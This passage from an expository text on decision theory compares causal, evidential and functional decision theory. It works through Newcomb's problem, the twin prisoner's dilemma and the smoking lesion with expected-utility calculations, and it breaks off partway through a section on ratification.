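This has the appeal of turning a dispute about rationality into a question of fact, but it also makes the right choice depend on a fact the agent may not know. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, works within their framework but allows that an agent might reasonably be unsure whether she is intervening. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks she is intervening with probability i, whichever act she performs, and otherwise follows her predisposition. If she averages over the two possibilities, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.98 × (1 − i) higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. One-boxing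 is better when this difference exceeds 0.001, so a probability of just over one in a thousand that she is not intervening is enough to make her one-box. Most causal theorists do not think an agent must be that confident that she is intervening for two-boxing to be rational.

Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, raises three problems for the proposal.

There may be no intervention to condition on. Suppose the agent's predisposition fully determines her act, and the predictor sometimes errs, but only because it sees that predisposition imperfectly. Then nothing else can influence the act. The agent still has a decision to make, in the ordinary sense that a robot running a program does, and decision theory should advise her.

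An event that makes an act independent of the agent's predisposition may not be a choice. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles that sometimes make her take one box regardless of her predisposition. These fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense because they are independent of the act's other causes. But the agent doesn't control them, so an option's value surely shouldn't be its value given that a fluctuation caused it.

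The remaining problem, which Schwarz takes from Stern's work, arises even for a genuine intervention. An agent is deciding whether to smoke, in a world where smoking has no effect on health. She gives equal credence to two hypotheses about the chances:

| | Chance of intervening to smoke | Chance of good health |
|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under each hypothesis, the intervention and good health are independent. But intervening to smoke is evidence for H₁, whose probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent's probability of good health conditional on that intervention is therefore

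0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

instead of 0.5. If she follows Glymour and Meek, she may smoke for the sake of her health, although she is certain that smoking does nothing for it.

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, proposes a variant of Lewis's theory that uses causal models. As Schwarz writes it out, the agent calculates

EU(A) = Σ_K P(K) · Σ_O P(O | do(A) & K) · V(O)

where each K is a causal model. Because the weights P(K) don't depend on the act, intervening to smoke no longer supports H₁, and the probability of good health stays at 0.5. Schwarz at first thought that this made the do-operator redundant. An agent could fix the content of box B within each K and then condition on her ordinary act, as Lewis's formula already allows. His later point about the minimality condition takes away much of that simplification. He ended up still more doubtful about using causal models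 in decision theory, since he also thinks that the agent in Newcomb's problem can hardly regard her decision as independent of what the predictor saw.

A different difficulty arises when the agent has evidence about the future. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), Hitchcock revisits Glymour and Meek's proposal and extends it to cases with crystal balls and time travellers. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern calls evidence about something downstream of one's choice "exotic", and shows that when an agent has such evidence, the causal Markov condition does not guarantee that an intervention is independent of what it doesn't affect.

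Suppose, for instance, that the agent in Newcomb's problem will intervene, that she is as likely to take one box as two, and that box B is as likely to be full as empty. A time traveller tells her truthfully that she won't leave with nothing. This rules out taking only an empty box B and leaves three equally probable combinations of act and contents. Box B is now certain to be full conditional on one-boxing, and has a 50% chance of being full conditional on two-boxing. One-boxing therefore looks better by $499,000, although her act still has no influence on the box. If she instead uses her new overall probability of a full box, two-thirds, for both acts, two-boxing is again better by $1,000.

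CDT's graphical rule has the same problem if OBS includes the time traveller's report and the agent conditions on it after the surgery. So the rule reliably states CDT only when the observation is not downstream of the act. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, a summary Stern wrote of his argument for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, suggests adding commonsense constraints on the chances of choices.

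These objections are much stronger against the claim that a decision *is* an intervention than against using the do-operator to build hypotheticals. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of CDT, do(ACT = a) is an instruction for altering a copy of the world-model. The agent doesn't have to believe that such an intervention will occur, so it doesn't matter whether one is available or whether her muscles might twitch. If she is unsure of the chances, she can alter each model in the same way without changing the weight she gives to each.

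But a causal theorist who takes this line still has to explain why the agent should ignore the causes of her act. Spohn's explanation builds on his thesis that agents have no decision-relevant probabilities for their own acts. A variable can have parents in a graph only if the model contains probabilities for it given those parents, so acts have no parents in a model that contains no probabilities for them. An outside observer can use the full graph, but the agent treats her own choice as replacing the causes that the observer sees. Surgery is then part of taking up an agent's point of view, and it doesn't require her act to be uncaused. However, this explanation depends on a controversial thesis about self-prediction.

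### Spohn's argument for one-boxing

Even if we accept the surgery, we have to decide which variable to set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenny Easwaran (2021) classifies Newcomb-like problems by their opportunities for causal intervention. In the graph above, setting the act leaves the probability of a full box at p, but setting the predisposition to one-boxing raises it to 0.99. A causal theorist who could set her predisposition before the prediction would therefore choose to be a one-boxer.

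Spohn uses this freedom to argue that CDT itself recommends one-boxing. He had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976 and accepted the usual reply that one-boxers get rich because the problem rewards irrationality. He now thinks that two-boxers' rationality must be a poor sort if they complain that irrationality is rewarded.

His argument starts from the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka invented in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours but has no lasting effects. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you get the money whether or not you then drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink. You know this in advance, so it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

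Spohn thinks the usual graphs leave out the variable that matters, the decision. By this he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. The graphs have a node only for the act of drinking. When we add a node for the decision, which you make before midnight, it has arrows to both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink causes you to get $10,000 and to be ill for an afternoon, so you should decide to drink. At noon you carry out the decision without deliberating further.

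He treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the agent's decision is the common cause of her act and the prediction, deciding to one-box causes a full box with probability 0.99. Deciding to one-box is then worth $990,000, and deciding to two-box is worth $11,000. All the arrows in this graph are ordinary causal ones, and none points backwards in time.

Spohn calls a graph with a decision node *reflexive*, because the agent uses it to reflect on how her own decision causes her act. Deleting this node gives an ordinary decision graph. But if the node was a common cause of the act and the prediction, the two remain correlated after it is deleted. Spohn represents this correlation with a "shadow arrow" from the act back to the prediction, a residue of the missing common cause. His general rule for deleting variables only produces arrows from earlier variables to later ones, so to justify this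 direction he also relies on the principle that acts have no parents, which rules out an arrow from the prediction to the act.

Ellery Eells had earlier put a decision node in the graph and reached the opposite result. In his version, another factor causes both the decision and the prediction. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about that factor from what she does, so her act gives her no evidence about what is in the opaque box, and she takes both boxes. The two graphs differ in whether the decision causes the prediction or shares a cause with it.

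Spohn applies the distinction to smoking. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, a person with the desire may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer other than through smoking, he thinks a rational person will not have the desire and so will not smoke. This is supposed to separate his position from EDT, since he counts a correlation as relevant only when the decision itself is the common cause.

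The obvious objection is that the agent in Newcomb's problem starts deliberating only when she is in front of the boxes, after the predictor has left, so her decision can't have caused the prediction. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberating reveals this commitment to her. He compares the commitment to her belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which she had before anyone asked her. He admits that this reply may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem.

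The commitment also has to bind her. In Spohn's graph, an intervention on the *act* erases the arrow from the decision to the act and doesn't change what is in the opaque box, so two-boxing still pays $1,000 more. If she can reconsider in front of the boxes, she should take both under CDT. Spohn rules this out by defining "being decided" to include refusing to reconsider, but then she has no choice left to make. His smoking example has the same difficulty. A person who already has the dangerous desire gains nothing by not smoking, because the harm comes from the desire.

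Many causal theorists will therefore say that Spohn has shown only that it is rational to become a committed one-boxer before the prediction, which they already accept. But his argument does expose the graphical rule's assumption that a decision has effects only through the act. A causal theorist who always intervenes on the act leaves out any other effects of the decision. In the toxin puzzle, for example, the scanner responds to the intention to drink, so you would be paid even if something stopped you from drinking.

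*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but it adds non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal model instead of using his reflexive graphs.

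## Functional decision theory: intervening on the output of the decision function

Spohn reached one-boxing by giving the agent's decision its own node. Because a decision is a physical event, he had to place that node before the prediction. Functional decision theory (FDT) also intervenes on something other than the act, but the variable it sets represents the output of the agent's decision function rather than an event. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) summarize the change as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

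### Two calculators

Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, we can be fairly sure the other will too, although no signal passes between them. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on that function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*.

Now suppose that a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. But their displays match because both calculators are computing 6288 + 1048, so if that sum came to something else, both displays would be different.

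Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the sums would match even without a common cause, such as the history of mathematics and engineering that calculators on Earth largely share. They say we would expect the same match from a calculator built on the other side of the universe by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down whatever the Paris calculator shows, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. This use of the term is wider than the definition by a shared function, since the scribe isn't adding anything up. In both uses, one thing would have been different if the other had been.

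In Newcomb's problem, the agent corresponds to one calculator and the predictor's model of her to the other. The model may be a simulation or a page of notes, and it may contain mistakes. These weaken the dependence between the two but don't remove it, just as a faulty circuit makes one calculator a less reliable guide to the other's output.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens to describe how FDT differs from CDT. If the word "box" occurs twice on a page, that is one word type with two tokens. A CDT agent intervenes on a token, her own physical act here and now. An FDT agent intervenes on the type, "what this decision function outputs on this input", and every token of it changes along with it, including one in a prediction that someone made before she was born. Under FDT she is still choosing an act, not a new algorithm for herself.

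### A node for an unfinished sum

Yudkowsky and Soares name several forerunners of FDT, including Spohn and Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* (2006) supplied a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. FDT developed directly from two posts on the forum LessWrong in August 2009.

In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the reader plays an AI's decision algorithm, a program S that receives an input X and must return an output. If S returns Y rather than Z, any program that calls S with input X receives Y, and Dai calls what happens next the computational consequences of the choice. The choice also has logical consequences, because another program may contain no copy of S but a differently written routine that always gives the same output, or only the first bit of it. Dai suggests viewing the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it, so choosing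 S's output means choosing how that larger program runs. This proposal became updateless decision theory, which, according to LessWrong's *updateless decision theory*, looks for the policy that is best by the agent's prior beliefs.

In the other post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that such consequences belong in a causal graph. In his example, calculators on Mars and Venus are both set to compute 123 × 456, and you know the exact initial state of each. By the causal Markov condition, once you know everything that acts on the two displays, seeing one should give you no information about the other. But if you haven't done the multiplication yourself, learning that the Mars calculator shows 56,088 lets you conclude that the Venus calculator shows it too. You already knew all the physical causes, so you must have been unsure about something else, which Yudkowsky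 says was the result of the multiplication. He gives that result its own node in the graph, with an arrow to each display.

A small calculation shows the node at work. Suppose you know that the product is either 56,088 or 56,086 and find the two equally likely. Each calculator shows the true product 99% of the time and the other number 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. At first, the Venus calculator has a 50% chance of showing 56,088. Once the Mars calculator shows it, your probability that 56,088 is the product goes up to 0.99, and your probability that the Venus calculator shows it goes up to

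0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802

An unknown physical cause of both displays would give the same figures and respond to surgery in the same way. If you force the Mars display to read 56,086, your probabilities for the Venus display don't change, but if you set the node for the product to 56,086, the probability that each display reads 56,086 becomes 0.99.

This argument works only for someone who hasn't done the calculation. Someone who has gives 56,088 a probability of 1, so for her neither display is evidence about the other. She can still set the node to another value, but the correlation that led us to add the node is gone. An FDT agent is in much the same position once she has predicted her own decision, so she has to use the arrows in her graph, rather than her probabilities, to work out what would follow from a different decision.

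Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) develops the idea at greater length, representing the decision as the output of a computational process. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Their paper later appeared in a philosophy journal as *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020).

### A model that contains the agent's own decision function

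An FDT agent's world-model has a variable for 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336, and variables for the outputs of many other functions. One of these stands for the output of FDT when it runs on this same model. Yudkowsky and Soares write it FDT(P, G, x), where P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. They underline P, G and x to show that the whole expression names a variable in the model. Without the underlining, it means the act that the calculation outputs.

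The name of this variable refers to the model, and the variable is part of the model. So the model has to contain a description of itself, which may sound as hopeless as painting a picture that includes a full-size copy of the picture. But a finite text can describe itself completely, by a technique called *quining* after the logician W. V. Quine. Consider this instruction:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

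Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with an exact copy of it. A computer program can reconstruct its own code in the same way. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result, his second recursion theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite from a 1938 paper. For any program that takes a program's code as one of its inputs, another program does the same work using its own code as that input. A program that carries out FDT can therefore refer to its own model in full.

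The agent can decide without first knowing what she will decide, because she needs only the name of the variable that represents her decision function's output, not its value. She sets this variable to one-boxing in one copy of her model and to two-boxing in another, so she never has to run her whole decision procedure inside itself to find out what it returns.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* describes a program that does get stuck. In the prisoner's dilemma, it runs its opponent's code against itself and cooperates if that code outputs "cooperate". When it meets its own copy, it runs the copy, which runs the original, and so on, so neither ever returns an answer.

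### The missing operator and the rule

The obvious way to state FDT would use an operator that Yudkowsky and Soares call *true*. For a mathematical sentence φ, P(· | true(φ)) would be the agent's distribution altered to represent a scenario in which φ holds. With such an operator she could ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false, two famous unproved claims about prime numbers. She could also evaluate each act a by

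E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

where V is again the utility of the outcome.

Nobody knows how to define this operator. Ordinary conditioning is undefined for every output except the actual one, because a fully informed distribution gives the others probability zero. Ordinary logic fails because every statement follows from a contradiction. An agent whose function outputs one-boxing could derive both that two-boxing would pay $1,000 and that it would pay nothing. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) discusses one approach based on graphs and another based on searching for proofs.

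Yudkowsky and Soares take the approach based on graphs, and so avoid having to define the operator. A CDT agent already needs a graph of what causes what. They give the FDT agent a graph that also records logical and mathematical dependence, and then reuse Pearl's do. The two rules choose the act a that maximises these quantities:

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

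FDT uses the same surgery as CDT but differs in two ways. FDT sets a node for the output of the agent's decision function, rather than a node for her physical act. It also treats what she has observed as an input to that function, so a new observation changes which node she sets, whereas a CDT agent conditions on the observation. In Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so only the first difference matters.

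Reusing do makes the calculation exact, but only because the graph already specifies what depends on the function's output. FDT advises one-boxing if the graph has an arrow from that output to the prediction, and not otherwise. How an agent could obtain this graph is an open problem. Arbital calls FDT "formally incomplete" because no general method exists for working out what would follow from a logical fact, and it treats the version that uses do as a special case.

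MacDermott and colleagues define FDT slightly differently. In their graphs, each ordinary variable has a parent that represents the mechanism behind it. For the agent's decision, this parent is her *decision rule*, which fixes what she does in each situation. Their FDT agent intervenes on the decision rule, and they interpret that intervention as logical rather than physical. On their account, FDT differs from CDT only in which node the agent intervenes on and which notion of causality she uses.

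### FDT's calculation for Newcomb's problem

In an FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, the output of her decision function has arrows to both her act and the prediction. The rest of the graph is the same as a CDT agent's, and the predictor is still right with probability 0.99 whatever the output.

Soares and Levinstein keep Lewis's dependency hypotheses but change what they are about. Each one now specifies what would happen if the agent's function gave each possible output. Newcomb's problem then has two hypotheses:

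| | Predictor models her correctly (0.99) | Predictor makes a mistake (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Function outputs "take only box B" | B is full: $1,000,000 | B is empty: $0 |
| Function outputs "take both boxes" | B is empty: $1,000 | B is full: $1,001,000 |

EU(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(two-box) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

So she takes one box. In CDT's table, the columns were "full whatever I do" and "empty whatever I do", and two-boxing was better by $1,000 in both. In FDT's table, two-boxing is worse by $999,000 in the first column and better by $1,001,000 in the second. The argument that two-boxing is better in every column no longer applies, because the agent holds different facts fixed.

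EDT gives the same two figures, but an EDT agent gets them by treating her act as evidence, whereas an FDT agent sets a variable and follows the arrows out of it. We can tell the two methods apart by making her certain that she will one-box. Her probability that box B is full is then 0.99, and the three theories value her options as follows:

| | Take only box B | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | undefined |
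| CDT | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The EDT agent again has no hypothetical for an act with probability zero. The CDT agent wants to take both boxes, so she has to give up her prediction. The FDT agent evaluates two-boxing the same way she did when she was unsure.

Her case also answers an objection that Yudkowsky and Soares call common. If the agent is nearly sure that the box is full, why doesn't she change her mind and take both? To evaluate two-boxing, she imagines that her function had a different output, in which case the predictor would probably have left the box empty. They compare this to supposing that Fermat's last theorem is false, in which case we should also expect certain curves to have different properties. The agent thinks it is a mistake to imagine a different act without also imagining a different result from the calculation that produces it.

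A causal theorist can fairly object that this only describes the hypothetical and doesn't defend it. The agent believes that the box is full and that her hand can't empty it, but she turns down $1,000 because of a scenario in which it is empty. The calculation shows what FDT recommends if the graph is right and hypotheticals should follow its arrows, but both assumptions need separate arguments.

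In Newcomb's problem, the value an FDT agent assigns to the act she chooses is also the amount she should expect to receive. This is an advantage over CDT whichever choice is rational. A CDT agent who hasn't predicted her own choice, and thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, values two-boxing at $501,000, but people who two-box receive $11,000 on average. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* counts this as a failure of prediction in CDT's surgery. A causal theorist may reply that these values only have to rank the acts correctly, and that the agent should update on her choice before betting on the result.

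### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

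The amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

MacDermott and colleagues use a version with computer programs to show that the question "what if I changed my policy?" can mean two things. The agent and her opponent have identical source code. On each machine, a compiler turns this code into a policy, which determines what that machine does.

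Read physically, changing my policy means changing what the compiler produced on my machine. The shared source code is a common cause of both policies, and the intervention erases the arrow from the code to mine. My opponent's policy stays as it was. If it cooperates with probability q, then

EU(cooperate) = 1,000,000q

EU(defect) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

and I should defect.

Under the logical interpretation, changing my policy means changing what my source code compiles into wherever anyone compiles it. My twin's policy then changes with mine, so I get $1,000,000 if I cooperate and $1,000 if I defect, and I should cooperate. Pearl's own notion of causality is physical. The logical notion uses the same graphs and the same graph surgery, but it requires an arrow from my policy to my twin's.

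MacDermott and colleagues draw the prediction in Newcomb's problem as depending on the agent's decision rule, and this dependence can be purely causal. The predictor studied the agent, so a different rule in her head would have caused a different prediction. A causal theorist who intervened on her rule instead of her act would therefore take one box. In the twin prisoner's dilemma she would still defect, because changing her own rule has no physical effect on her twin. This makes the twin prisoner's dilemma a better test than Newcomb's problem of whether we need logical dependence at all.

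This also affects how often FDT needs an impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. She could have had a different one, so this supposition isn't contradictory. They reply that the variant doesn't avoid the problem, because the predictor predicts the function she actually has, and she must still imagine that function's output being different. That doesn't seem to follow if the predictor learned about her by examining her, since if she had used a different function, the predictor would have examined that one. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of their paper, asks why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood and offers a contingent alternative.

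Their reply is stronger for twins. Building the agent differently would not change a twin whom someone else built. The agent could instead suppose a change in whatever made them alike, such as shared source code or a shared upbringing. But two agents who arrived at the same decision function independently, like the human and alien calculators, share no such cause. A theory that recommends cooperation between them because their choices depend on each other needs something like a logical variable. Someone who finds cooperation absurd in that case has a reason to reject FDT that doesn't depend on any view about predictors.

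### Partial twins and groups

Real people are never exact copies. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a full account of FDT would need a theory of similarity between algorithms, and that none exists. We can still ask how confident the agent must be. Let k be her probability that the other player computes the same function as she does, and suppose that otherwise the other player's choice doesn't depend on hers at all. Cooperating gains $999,000 if they compute the same function and loses $1,000 if they don't, so she should cooperate when

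999,000k > 1,000(1 − k)

k > 0.001

The threshold is this low only because of the payoffs. In Arbital's version, each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Cooperating gains $1 if the other player computes the same function and loses $1 if not, so an FDT agent cooperates only if k is above one half. With payoffs like these, it will defect against most strangers.

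Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to voting. An agent can spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and she receives $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all vote. If all ten follow FDT, each of them supposes that the function they share outputs "vote", expects $999,000, and votes. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, each of ten CDT agents will stay at home unless she is already convinced that the other nine will vote.

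But with these numbers, a CDT agent should vote as long as she thinks the chance that all nine others will vote is above 0.001. If she thinks they decide independently, each needs to be only about 46% likely to vote, because 0.46⁹ is about 0.001. CDT therefore allows the group to settle into either voting or staying at home, depending on what its members expect of each other. FDT recommends the better of the two, provided that the members share a decision function.

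### When the three rules agree

Most decisions involve neither twins nor predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares state a condition under which all three theories assign an act the same expected utility: according to the agent's graph, her act causes every correlation between it and other variables. The only exception is the variable for her decision function, on which the act may depend. In that case

E(V | ACT = a) = E(V | do(ACT = a)) = E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

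EDT, CDT and FDT agree about the student whose textbook works. Studying correlates with passing only because it helps him pass, and his decision function affects the exam only through whether he studies. Whether he conditions on studying, intervenes on it or intervenes on his function, he passes with probability 0.9, and studying is worth 0.1. If a teacher who knows how he reasons has already written the exam, and made it easier if she expected him to study, his function also affects his result through her prediction. FDT and EDT count the easier exam in favour of studying, but CDT does not.

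We have to apply the condition to the paths in the graph and not just to the correlations in the distribution, because a correlation can disappear while the arrows remain. If an agent is certain that she will take one box, her act doesn't vary in her distribution, so it correlates with nothing and the condition, taken literally, holds. But CDT still values two-boxing at $991,000, while FDT values it at $11,000. For EDT to agree with CDT and FDT, every act must also have a probability above zero.

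Arbital argues from this agreement that theories of FDT's kind have no disadvantage, because they do as well as their rivals on ordinary problems and strictly better on problems with predictors and copies. A reader replying to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* devised a counterexample. You submit a program to a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets nothing. The other programs all follow timeless decision theory and know which program you submitted. Each is equally likely to play against yours or another of these programs.

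If you submit a CDT program, the others calculate that cooperating yields 5 half of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2.5, while defecting yields 1. They cooperate, your program defects, and it gets 6. If you submit a timeless program, everyone cooperates and it gets only 5. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed success only for problems in which the payoff depends on an agent's decision and not on the algorithm that produces it. The other programs in this tournament respond to how your program's decision depends on theirs, so a CDT program and a timeless program that make the same move face different payoffs.

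## Same probabilities, different graphs: Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act correlates with the contents of box B because a predictor studied how she reasons. An act can also correlate with something that doesn't depend on her reasoning. The standard example is the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms (1980).

An agent is deciding whether to smoke. In her world smoking is harmless, but some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get this cancer. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion or do anything about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, even if she dies soon afterwards, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

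### One distribution for two problems

Gibbard and Harper saw that this is Newcomb's problem with different labels. Yudkowsky and Soares set out the translation in a table, which in plain words comes to this:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion problem |
|---|---|
| One-boxing predisposition | No lesion |
| Two-boxing predisposition | Lesion |
| Predictor expects one-boxing | No cancer |
| Predictor expects two-boxing | Cancer |
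| Box B is full | Alive |
| Box B is empty | Dead |
| Take only box B | Refrain |
| Take both boxes | Smoke |

The 1% of cases in which the predictor is wrong correspond to the 1% of people who get cancer without the lesion or have the lesion but don't get cancer. The payoffs are also the same. A smoker who survives gets $1,001,000, and a non-smoker who dies gets nothing.

An EDT agent therefore values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, and refrains. These figures assume, as the relabelled distribution does, that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. But she would refrain on much weaker evidence. Her chance of surviving is 0.99 − 0.98 × P(lesion), so refraining has the higher news value whenever

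0.98 × [P(lesion | smoke) − P(lesion | refrain)] > 0.001

A difference of just over a tenth of a percentage point is enough. Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that, by the same reasoning, people should give up coffee if a gene caused both cancer and a taste for coffee.

A CDT agent can also reuse her causal graph. The lesion takes the place of the predisposition, with one arrow to her act and another to cancer. When she intervenes on her act, she erases the arrow from the lesion to the act, so her chance of having the lesion stays at some value p whether she smokes or not. Smoking is better by $1,000 whatever the value of p.

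So EDT recommends one-boxing and refraining from smoking, while CDT recommends two-boxing and smoking. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper thought that a rational agent has to choose one of these pairs. Causal theorists have used this to argue for two-boxing. They say that refraining is plainly irrational and that one-boxing is irrational by analogy, because the agent's choice can't fill the box any more than it can remove the lesion.

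Yudkowsky (2010) argues against the analogy by imagining a CDT agent who is offered two binding commitments. One takes effect before the prediction and binds her to take only box B. The other takes effect before the cancer spreads and stops her from smoking. She accepts the first because it causes the predictor to fill box B, but rejects the second because it would cost her $1,000 without improving her health.

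The timing isn't quite parallel, because the lesion is already there when she makes the second commitment. But an earlier commitment not to smoke wouldn't have prevented the lesion either. The relabelling leaves out a causal difference between the two problems. It puts the lesion where Newcomb's problem has the agent's predisposition, but the lesion causes her predisposition to smoke. If we give that predisposition its own node, the arrow to cancer starts at the lesion, whereas in Newcomb's problem the arrow to the prediction starts at the predisposition. Changing the agent's predisposition would therefore change the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but wouldn't change whether she gets cancer in the smoking lesion problem.

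A causal theorist can agree with all of this and still take both boxes, because it is too late to change the prediction. She only has to give up the claim that the two problems are alike in every respect that could matter.

### FDT's calculation for the smoking lesion

An FDT agent needs a different graph for each problem. In Newcomb's problem, the output of her decision function has arrows to both her act and the prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, the output has an arrow to her act but not to cancer, because the cancer would develop in the same way whatever the output was.

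The lesion must still influence her act, and Yudkowsky and Soares represent this influence with two utility functions. Someone with the lesion has U_S, on which smoking is worth $1,000. Someone without it has U_R, which is the same except that smoking is worth −$1. An agent's utilities are part of her world-model, which is an input to FDT, so the graph has two variables for the outputs of decision functions, one for each utility function. The lesion determines which of the two controls her act. The agent doesn't know which utility function she has, even though she calculates with it.

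Suppose that she in fact has U_S. Let p be her probability that she has the lesion, and q her probability that the function with U_R would output "smoke". She intervenes on the output of the function with U_S. This doesn't change p, and the two hypotheticals give

EU(smoke) = p × (10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)

EU(refrain) = p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)

The $10,000 is the expected value of a 1% chance of surviving with the lesion, and the $990,000 is the expected value of a 99% chance of surviving without it. Smoking is better by p × $1,000 because all the other terms cancel, so she smokes.

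A CDT agent would value smoking at the full $1,000 more than refraining. If p is one half, the FDT agent values it at only $500 more, because her hypothetical sets the output of one function, and in her model that function controls her body only if she has the lesion. If she doesn't have it, the other function controls her body, and her hypothetical doesn't change that function's output.

An agent with U_R does the same calculation and finds that smoking would cost her (1 − p) × $1, so she refrains. The correct value of q is therefore zero, which means that FDT agents smoke exactly when they have the lesion. An FDT agent who understands this and finds herself deciding to smoke learns that she will probably die of cancer. She still smokes, because she is just as likely to have the lesion in the hypothetical where she refrains.

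FDT now recommends one-boxing and smoking, the combination that Gibbard and Harper thought inconsistent. But the formula gives this result only because Yudkowsky and Soares draw no arrow from the function's output to cancer. With that arrow, the same rule would recommend not smoking. They justify leaving it out by calling the correlation between smoking and cancer "merely statistical", which isn't quite right, since the lesion causes both. Their better reason is that the cancer, unlike the prediction in Newcomb's problem, doesn't depend on the function's output.

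### The tickle defence

Evidentialists can recommend smoking without using a causal graph. Ellery Eells's tickle defence relies on the lesion causing people to smoke by making them want to. Before deciding, the agent should notice how much she wants to smoke (the "tickle") and condition on that. The desire is evidence that she has the lesion, but if the lesion affects her choice only through the desire, choosing to smoke gives her no further evidence.

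For example, suppose half of all people have the lesion, and 90% of people with it and 10% of people without it crave cigarettes. An agent who notices a craving raises her probability of having the lesion from 0.5 to 0.9. Her chance of survival is now 0.99 − 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.108 whether she smokes or not. Smoking is worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000, so EDT recommends smoking.

A lesion might also push people towards smoking without causing a craving they could notice. Eells's fuller version, sometimes called the metatickle defence, covers this case by having the agent take account of her own deliberation. She works out which act her current beliefs and desires favour, treats this as further evidence about herself, updates her probabilities and calculates again. The lesion affects her act only through the beliefs and desires that go into her decision, so once she knows all of these, her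 act is no longer evidence of the lesion.

The same procedure leads the agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as in Eells's graph with a decision node, because she knows her own reasoning and so learns nothing more about box B from her act.

An evidentialist who wants to smoke and one-box could reply that the predictor may know more about her than she does. If the predictor is right about 99% of the people who share every belief and desire she can detect in herself, her act is still evidence about the box, and EDT still recommends one-boxing. This reply requires her self-knowledge to be incomplete. If her known beliefs and desires settled her choice, everyone who shared them would choose the same act. The other act would then have probability zero, and she would again face the problem of conditioning on it.

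### Ratification

In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey repairs his theory by having the agent choose only acts she would still endorse after deciding on them. The procedure separates deciding on an act from performing it. For each option, the agent supposes that she has finally decided on it, then uses the probabilities she would have in that case to compare performing it with performing the others. The option is *ratifiable* if it does at least as well as any other.

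In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the prediction correlates with her decision, and that any last-minute slip between decision and act is independent of the prediction. Then her options are worth:

| | Perform one-boxing | Perform two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Having decided to one-box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
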